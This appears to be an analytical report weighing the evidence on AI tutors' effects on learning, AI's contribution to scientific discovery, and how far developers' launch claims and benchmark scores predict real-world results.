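*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares two groups of pupils revising for GCSE science, which pupils in England study until they are about 16. Pupils who revised with an AI tutor called Medly averaged 13.95 marks, and pupils who revised as usual averaged 11.39. The standard deviation was about 7.8 marks, so the difference of 2.56 marks is an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and the control group lost more of them, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

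Contractor and Reyes cite two useful benchmarks. The median effect in 747 randomised trials of educational programmes was 0.10, and structured human tutoring raises scores by about 0.29. But effects on different tests are not directly comparable, because it is much easier to raise scores on five questions about that morning's lesson than on a year-end exam.

### Trials in schools and universities

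In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested an after-school programme in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Contractor and Reyes' summary of the trial covers 759 students. When tested without AI, students in the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than students outside it on an English test, and 0.21 higher on the school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam result is more convincing because nobody wrote the exam to suit the programme. But the trial tested the teacher, the sessions and the chatbot together, so it cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

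A trial in Turkish high schools had a very different result. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 839 students to practise mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the group without AI, but on a later exam taken without AI they scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than that group, or about 5 points out of 100. Students with the hint version scored about the same on the exam as the group without AI.

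Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, which funded the study. In spring 2025, the students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In half of the rooms, students were allowed to use AI and were given a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. All students then took a test without AI, and nearly all came back about a week later for another test and another essay, again without AI.

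| Measure | Average without AI access | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points (0.21) |
| Essay written with AI allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 (0.34) |
| Essay written a week later without AI | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 (0.24) |

The test gain fell by almost half within a week when measured in points, but by only a quarter when measured in standard deviations, because scores on the second test varied less. Both estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with no fading.

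The immediate gain may be overstated, because students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result is more trustworthy, but less certain statistically. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

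Students without AI access greatly overestimated its benefit. They guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Students with access guessed 3 points, which is close to the measured effect.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan required 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. On the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the other group scored 48%.

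That gain is about 0.35 standard deviations, but three things make it hard to interpret. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it, which could make the gain look larger or smaller depending on who left. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the exam, so some of the gain may come from better notes. And because the students were studying language models, those who used ChatGPT were practising with an example of their subject, which they wouldn't be if they were studying chemistry.

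Anand and Idan also varied how beginners used ChatGPT. A fourth hour of study each day made no difference to their scores. Beginners who received a list of the main topics in a sensible order scored 45%, compared with 38% for those without one, though the difference could be due to chance.

Across 14 earlier trials that tested students without AI, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average effect of 0.19 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Some of the largest effects come from small trials, such as 0.86 for one way of using AI in a trial with 95 students and 0.52 in a trial with 70. Of the four trials with more than 500 students, two found gains between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other two, in Turkey and at the University of Nottingham, found none. Small trials that find no effect are less likely to be published, so 0.19 may be too high.

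### Trials of tutoring products

Google and its partner Fab AI ran one of the largest company trials, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Half of the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other half had ordinary lessons for the same number of hours. Google hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests, which makes it less likely that the questions favoured the product.

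The pupils with Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the effect could be large or barely noticeable. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* calls the effect in this trial and one other "profound", a stronger claim than this interval supports.

Google also gives a figure of 0.38 for pupils who used Guided Learning for at least 12 hours. This is roughly the overall effect divided by the 69% of pupils who did so:

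0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37

The 0.38 figure, like the one for regular Copilot users, leaves out any gain from lighter use. It is probably too high, because Google estimates that every additional hour helped.

Pupils who started out better at mathematics gained more. The implied gain is about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average, and only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it. Google suspects that weak reading and computer skills held some pupils back. Teachers planned the Gemini lessons, had pupils work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the result does not apply to a pupil using a chatbot alone.

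Google converts its result of 0.258 standard deviations into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. Such conversions depend heavily on the country. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of an American mathematics tutor called Goblins that counted an effect of 0.11 as three months. At that rate, Google's result would be about seven months. Google's estimate is higher because pupils in poorer countries tend to gain fewer standard deviations in a year of school.

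The Goblins study is weak evidence because it compared pupils who solved at least two problems a week with similar pupils who did less, and the more motivated pupils might have improved anyway. The non-profit Accelerate commissioned the study and hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used the tutor and Khan Academy's exercises during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This is similar to the gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so the tutor seems to have added little.

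Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. According to Chalkbeat, in many messages pupils went off-topic or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan stresses a higher figure from the same study, 0.14, and notes that Khan Academy neither designed nor ran the trial. The 0.14 is the estimated effect of taking part actively for a full year, while 0.06 to 0.08 is the effect of being offered the program.

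Other tutors have had the same difficulty. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports on a study in two American school districts where young children were supposed to practise reading with an AI tutor for an hour a week. LA School Report puts the actual weekly averages at about two minutes in one district and five in the other, far too little to test whether the tutor works.

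Tutoring can look much more effective when it is compared with no teaching. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Handshake AI, tested 13 AI tutors with 2,383 students in summer 2026. The tutors included recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tutored students spent an hour preparing for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. On a test straight afterwards, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students who had watched unrelated videos.

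Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI tutoring was equivalent to tutoring by a person. They had decided to call the two equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than 4.09 points, which is two-thirds of the AI tutors' gain. They estimated that AI was 0.58 points behind, but it could plausibly be about 2 points worse. The two were also equivalent for mathematics alone, but they could not establish this for the verbal section. A session with the cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents, compared with about $75 an hour for a person, so a slightly worse result could still be good value. They did not test whether students still remembered the material a week later.

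A university trial found that an AI tutor can also do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that the University of Maryland had built on GPT-4o. The provost, a co-author, had asked for a trial before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower with the assistant.

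This is a serious warning, but if students lose marks for missing a quiz or an assignment, their grades can fall even when they know just as much. There were also only thirty instructors, so a few strict markers in one group could noticeably affect the results. A common exam without AI would have measured learning more directly.

### Learning on the job

Workers usually use AI to finish a task, and any learning is a by-product. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. Most of the researchers worked for the firm, and one worked at OpenAI, whose staff helped design the tasks.

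One group of consultants received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time. The other learned to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions, and similar resources. The consultants then had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the other group.

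The consultants probably never acquired the skill, since three hours is very little time to learn data science and their job was to complete the tasks. The experiment therefore does not show that they forgot it. The number of participants is also unclear, because the paper gives 573 in its summary but says elsewhere that 986 consultants took part and 487 submitted work. If so many left before the end, the people who remained in one group may have differed from those who remained in the other. Still, consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse at predicting which problems it could solve, which matters for any employer.

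Programmers can learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Contractor and Reyes report that the developers in that study who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. *(Im)Paired Programming* similarly found that people who used coding agents understood their code less well.

Other workers have kept some of their gains. In the Argentine experiment, the less educated participants still did somewhat better on a later task without the assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found signs of lasting learning among customer-support agents, who see similar problems every day and so have many chances to practise what the assistant suggests. The German apprentices did no worse without AI, but they took the test immediately afterwards.

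The longest of these trials suggests that the effect depends on experience. For three months, Google had some practising patent lawyers use an AI drafting tool in their normal work. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool showed better judgement afterwards than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them scored high and more scored low. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registration of the same trial, lawyers repeat drafting and reviewing tasks after three months, and outside raters score the work without knowing who had access to AI.

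One possible reason is that senior lawyers can tell which suggestions are good and learn from the differences, while some juniors accept suggestions they do not understand. If so, some juniors are falling behind even though the average is zero, which is a problem for a firm that trains them.

### Does it help to withhold the answers?

The Turkish trial suggests that students learn from a tutor that gives hints but not from one that solves the problem for them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies, found that tutors with such restrictions showed more promise than general chatbots. Stanford SCALE's November 2026 update of the review includes 52 studies, but only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools.

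The rule does not fit the trials very well. The table compares the trials' effects on how students did in tests taken without AI. It includes a trial by Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, in which programming students worked for 90 minutes with ChatGPT, a specially built AI tutor or no AI.

| Trial | Tool | How the tool helps | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
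| Turkey | GPT-4 | Gives answers | −0.19 |
| Turkey | GPT-4 with restrictions | Gives hints | −0.01 |
| Munich | ChatGPT | Gives answers | −0.01 |
| Munich | Specially built tutor | Guides the student | −0.07 |
| Tennessee | Khanmigo | Coaches without giving answers | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini's Guided Learning | Mostly asks guiding questions | +0.26 |
| Middlebury College | ChatGPT | Gives answers | +0.21 after a week |

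In Turkey, hints prevented the harm, but students learned no more than they would have without AI. In Munich, the two tools had nearly the same result. At Middlebury, ordinary ChatGPT helped even though students could ask it to write the whole essay.

These comparisons mix different subjects, ages and lengths of study. A fairer test is to give people the same AI model and randomly vary how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering students towards doing more of the work themselves raised their later scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The exceptions were the Munich and Nottingham trials. In Nottingham, students learning Esperanto received written advice on using ChatGPT. They pasted fewer questions into it but did no better on the exam.

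Most of the six studies did not test the rule, although their results appear to favour it four to two. One study had students take notes, for example, and another gave them a structured series of prompts. Only the Turkish and Munich trials compared an ordinary chatbot with a tutor built to guide students, and their results conflict.

How students use the tool may matter more than what it refuses to do. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes read the chats and separated students who had mainly asked for explanations from those who had ChatGPT write for them. Students who had ChatGPT write for them produced essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's while AI was available, but slightly worse a week later. Those who asked for explanations still had higher test scores after a week.

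The contrast is striking, but the second group had only seven students. When an AI model sorted the same chats, it put 18 students in that group, so the result also depends on how the chats are sorted. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who wanted explanations may have been more interested in the subject. The same problem affects an experiment on persistence by Liu and co-authors (not the Maryland team), in which people who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher without AI than people who asked for answers. Shen and Tamkin likewise found that programmers who asked for explanations of the code did better than those who just had the AI write it.

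Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a model of effort. Students learn by reading and writing, and a good essay normally requires both. A chatbot that explains things helps students learn more from each minute of reading, but if it writes the essay for them, students who don't care about learning the subject lose a reason to read or write. The same tool can therefore help one student and harm another, depending on what they want from it and how the course awards marks.

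This explanation also accounts for the Khanmigo results, which the rule about answers does not. Withholding answers stops pupils from having the tutor do their work, but it doesn't get them to do the work themselves, and many ignored Khanmigo.

The time students spend on their work also matters. Students in the Middlebury study spent about as long on the task with or without AI, whereas students at home can stop as soon as their homework is done. Strömberg and colleagues found that AI lowered the exam scores of Chinese secondary-school students, with the loss concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as those without it scored just as well.

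## Does science advance faster?

No test can measure whether science as a whole has advanced. Papers are easy to count, but a thousand of them may contain one important discovery or none. It can take years to find out which, because other researchers first have to repeat the work, build on it or turn it into something useful. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI in Science*, a study led by Google, that publications, citations and patents appear with a delay and are an imperfect guide to who uses AI.

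Developers have made large claims about AI's effect on science. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), OpenAI said in January 2026 that scientists' rapid adoption of AI and the good results were signs of a "new acceleration phase" in science. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) was more cautious, saying that AI has the potential to accelerate discovery dramatically.

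### Mathematical problems that AI has solved

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of a benefit. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof also existed in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI published both versions that month (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

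Other results followed quickly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is impractical. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came in November.

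These cases avoid most of the difficulties in measuring other benefits. The counterfactual is unusually clear, because specialists had tried and failed for decades to solve the problems. Evaluators don't have to ask users whether they feel more productive. The output is itself the benefit being measured, because the work was meant to find out whether the statement is true.

A true theorem may still have little practical value. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, covers an AI-generated proof about multiplying large tables of numbers, a calculation that much of computing relies on. For tables with n rows and n columns, the best possible method needs about n^2.25 steps. The previous record was about n^2.37. With 10,000 rows, the new method would need about a third as many steps:

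10,000^2.25 ÷ 10,000^2.37 = 10,000^(−0.12) ≈ 0.33

But this ignores each method's fixed overhead, which was so large for the earlier record holders that nobody used them on real computers. The proof is immediately useful to theorists, many of whom expected the exponent to be 2 and can now stop looking for a method that achieves this.

The proofs are weaker evidence about everyday research. OpenAI chose the problems and published the successes, so outsiders can't calculate how often its models fail or what an average attempt costs. Mathematicians can also check a proof without running lab experiments or clinical trials, and few other sciences have anything like Lean, the software that checks proofs automatically.

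In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes academic scientists who read about problems AI models have solved, then feel a disconnect when they try the models on their own work. Schwartz got better results by letting Claude look for problems that suited it, which led to a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these applications were correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

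Another physicist, von Hippel, publicly challenged AI companies to complete a calculation that seemed out of reach because it required so much computation. Claude completed it within a month (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). Von Hippel chose a calculation rather than a new idea because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Both accounts are guest posts on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic is unlikely to publish many accounts of failure.

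AI use among ordinary mathematicians is growing fast. Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of math preprints (papers posted online before journal review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so most acknowledgements were for smaller contributions.

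### What scientists use models for

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is one of the largest studies of how people use AI in everyday research. It covers 207,049 research sessions from personal accounts between 2 August and 30 September 2026, including 78,135 in Claude Code. A model sorted the sessions into fixed categories, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT messages, and the researchers kept only the labels.

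The table compares the sessions with estimates of how researchers divide their research time, which leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties.

| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
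| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results and gathering data second. Relative to the time they spend on each task, scientists use Claude least for the work they consider most important and most for tasks that AI can already do well. EconoTimes reports that tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings made up about twice as large a share of Claude use as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code use.

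The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The survey respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. Computer science accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions but only 4.3% of the world's researchers. The people in those sessions might have ranked data analysis higher than the survey respondents did. An idea can also come up in a session that the model labels as data analysis. Low use doesn't always mean that AI failed, because some scientists prefer to develop their own ideas.

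The labels are also imperfect. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the study, reports a test on 5,000 synthetic transcripts. The model identified the field correctly in 83% of them but the exact task in only 69%. When the researchers left out transcripts that contained the wording of the label, accuracy on tasks fell to 64%. The broad categories in the table should be more reliable than the exact task labels, since many mistakes will be between similar tasks.

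As in software, the slowest step that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a typical research project could get. Data analysis and writing take up 43.6% of research time. If AI halved the time for both, a project that used to take 100 days would take about 78. If AI did both instantly, the project would still take about 56 days, and researchers would spend about half of those gathering data.

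Physical work limits research less in fields without laboratories. In Anthropic's scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI, and rises 15- to 16-fold if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Anthropic presents these figures as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts, and nobody has yet observed a doubling.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. All three work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science. This need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that analysis is most common, because the two companies used different categories and their products attract different people.

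Liao and colleagues also found that scientists who were exploring possible directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. A follow-up can mean that the answer was bad or that a good answer raised another question, so the figure is not an error rate.

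Scientists are enthusiastic about AI. In the OpenAI study, 98% of survey respondents expected it to speed up discovery in their field. The more than 600 scientists in Google's survey reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, more than three times the savings reported by American workers who use AI, and said they spent most of the saved time on research. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and respondents' expectations don't show that discovery is speeding up.

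The scientists in Google's survey also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number it generates each month from 10 to 15. After a year it has still tested only 120, and another 60 are waiting. The extra hypotheses help only if the laboratory can tell which ones are most promising. Respondents also said they spent substantial time verifying what AI produced, and they reported a shift towards safer questions. If that shift is real, AI could speed up individual projects while making important discoveries less likely.

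Choosing well requires judging evidence, which is hard to do with current tools. Three researchers who had tried Claude Science told The Scientist they would keep using it. But one of them, Lecoq, could only partly get it to account for the quality of papers when it reviewed the literature. A review that just counts papers for and against an idea can reach the wrong conclusion if most of the papers are bad.

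### How many papers involve AI

Scientific papers provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Actual use is probably much higher than the disclosed 17%. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that became more common after chatbots spread. By the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained more of these words than expected. The two percentages come from different sets of papers, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how many authors don't disclose their use.

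To estimate from word counts how many papers used a model, researchers need to know how often each word would have appeared without chatbots, and they can't observe that after November 2022. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) describes an analysis of astronomy papers that raises this problem. The analysis estimates that over half of recent papers used a model and that very few declared it.

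Neither method shows whether AI improved the science. Kobak estimates that authors used a model for 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections but only 32% in methods sections. Much of this use may therefore be help with wording, which is valuable to scientists who write in a second language but doesn't make an experiment more accurate. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers briefly record, as they work, which choices AI shaped. Others could then use these records to compare projects in which AI chose the question with projects in which it corrected the grammar.

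AI use may also harm science in ways that appear only later. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) ran a commercial AI detector on the abstracts of about 226,000 American dissertations in science and engineering. The detector found AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026 and none before 2023. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year.

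Gross and colleagues worry that students who don't write up their own work miss part of their training. The career data can't distinguish this from the possibility that students who already planned to work in industry cared less about the dissertation.

### More papers, but perhaps not more knowledge

If AI helps scientists finish papers, the number of papers should rise. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions on its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, in November 2026, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The number doubled even though the conference now limits each author to five submissions.

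Some of the increase may be real progress, since AI has proved important theorems in this field. But the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video of an author explaining the work, and publishes all submissions with the authors' names. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward. If committees stop counting papers because the count is no longer meaningful, economists can't rely on it to measure scientific progress either.

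The growth in submissions is uneven across fields. Telescoper, who edits an astrophysics journal, attributes much of the increase there to people using AI to write plausible but flawed papers quickly. In biology and medicine, openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) reports more AI-assisted submissions, but not yet the deluge that other archives are experiencing.

Even good work may not reach publication. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers in February and March 2026. Twenty percent used coding agents at least weekly. Over six months, those users started about 10% more empirical projects and posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they did not submit more papers to journals.

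Early adopters may have needed more than a few months to get a paper ready for a journal. Agents may also help more with starting a project than with finishing it, as with code. The comparison can't show whether agents caused any of the differences, because early adopters may already have been more productive. Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to Claude, and is now running a randomised experiment that should give a better answer.

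### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that might be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. One randomly chosen group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

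Help from the models made no significant difference to how many participants completed a core set of tasks (5.2% with the models, 6.6% without). So few succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. In a later analysis that pooled the separate tasks, the estimated success rate with the models was about 1.4 times the rate without them, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and slight harm.

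The result is a reason not to infer laboratory skill from written tests, on which the same models did very well. A beginner who gets a correct explanation can still contaminate the sample. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may benefit more from a good suggestion.

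### Who made the discovery, and does the drug work?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

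CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

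The dispute matters for measuring benefits even if everyone acted honestly. If the agents needed close guidance from experts, the announcement overstates what they can do alone. If the Copenhagen team already had the result, the agents brought its publication forward by at most a few months. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so the value of the discovery was unknown.

Medicine has a better test of value in clinical trials, but they are slow. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with generative AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Phase 3 is the large final test that normally comes before approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls the trial the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI.

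The earlier evidence is encouraging but limited. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo, but each group had only about 18 patients. The lead investigator of the new trial expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

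Insilico had announced the candidate in early 2021, so patients would get the drug about nine years later. AI may have designed the molecule in months instead of years, but most of the wait comes from testing it on people. Approval would also not show that AI finds better drugs than other methods. To show that, researchers would have to compare what share of AI-designed and conventional candidates pass each trial phase, which takes dozens of drugs. And rentosertib came from Insilico's own specialised software, so its success would be little evidence about general-purpose models.

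### A welcome result that MIT disavowed

In late 2024, a paper by Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to provide the missing evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and new product prototypes rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

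Economists had been looking for a study like this, with random assignment, a real workplace and a chain of results from discovery to product. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper publicly. Acemoglu's support is notable because his own forecast of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest. The paper spread widely before any journal had accepted it.

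In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy.

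The paper's disappearance removes the evidence for its numbers, and any later estimate that relied on them needs to be recalculated. It doesn't show that AI is useless in materials research. The case also shows that a convincing study design is worth little if nobody can check that the experiment took place. The company was unnamed, so readers could not ask it whether the tool, the scientists or the random order existed. But they could have asked the author to let an independent researcher contact the company and inspect the original records, which would have tested the paper's most basic claim while protecting the company's trade secrets.

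## How well do launch claims and test scores predict results in use?

Most of the field evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced. Someone deciding whether to buy the newest model has little evidence beyond its developer's launch claims and its test scores. Only some of those claims are precise enough to prove false.

### What developers claim at launch

Claims about test scores are the easiest to check. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that those test takers probably included many who were retaking the exam after failing it. Among people who passed, GPT-4 would have ranked at about the 48th percentile. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a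 mathematics test from Epoch AI. Anyone with access to the problems can repeat that test, and a much lower score would refute the claim.

Customers' testimonials are harder to check. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed on a report from Stripe that the model had made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, and that the work would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Stripe could document the one day, but the two months are an estimate, because no team did the work by hand. A fair test would randomly assign similar jobs to teams with and without the model and count all the hours, including review, until the new code worked.

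Developers also choose which customers to quote. Several customers quoted in OpenAI's announcement, such as the legal software company Harvey, sell products built on AI models, so praising a new model also advertises their own products.

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that its own protein design experts had used Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, to speed up "aspects of the drug design process by around 10 times". Researchers could test this by giving the same protein targets to two groups of experts, one with the model and one without, and comparing how long each group took to find a usable candidate. Anthropic would first have to specify which aspects it meant. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra needs about 47% less time per computer task is based on a simulation that compared it with OpenAI's previous model and involved no people.

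To check a claim that an AI product helps people learn, researchers need to test those people without AI. Google launched Gemini's Guided Learning in August 2025 as a way to get "from answers to understanding". A trial could prove this claim false if pupils who used Guided Learning understood no more afterwards than pupils who did not.

Claims about benefits to society are usually too vague to test. Anthropic wrote in June that models like Fable 5 "have the potential to do profound good for the world". No measurement could refute this, because a model that had done no good could still have the potential to do it.

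### The Remote Labor Index

Some newer tests use real work, so their scores should be closer to the results a customer would get. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay. The Decoder reports that it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only a recorded voice-over. Another is to produce a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

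The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's work at least as good. The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the version from November 2026.

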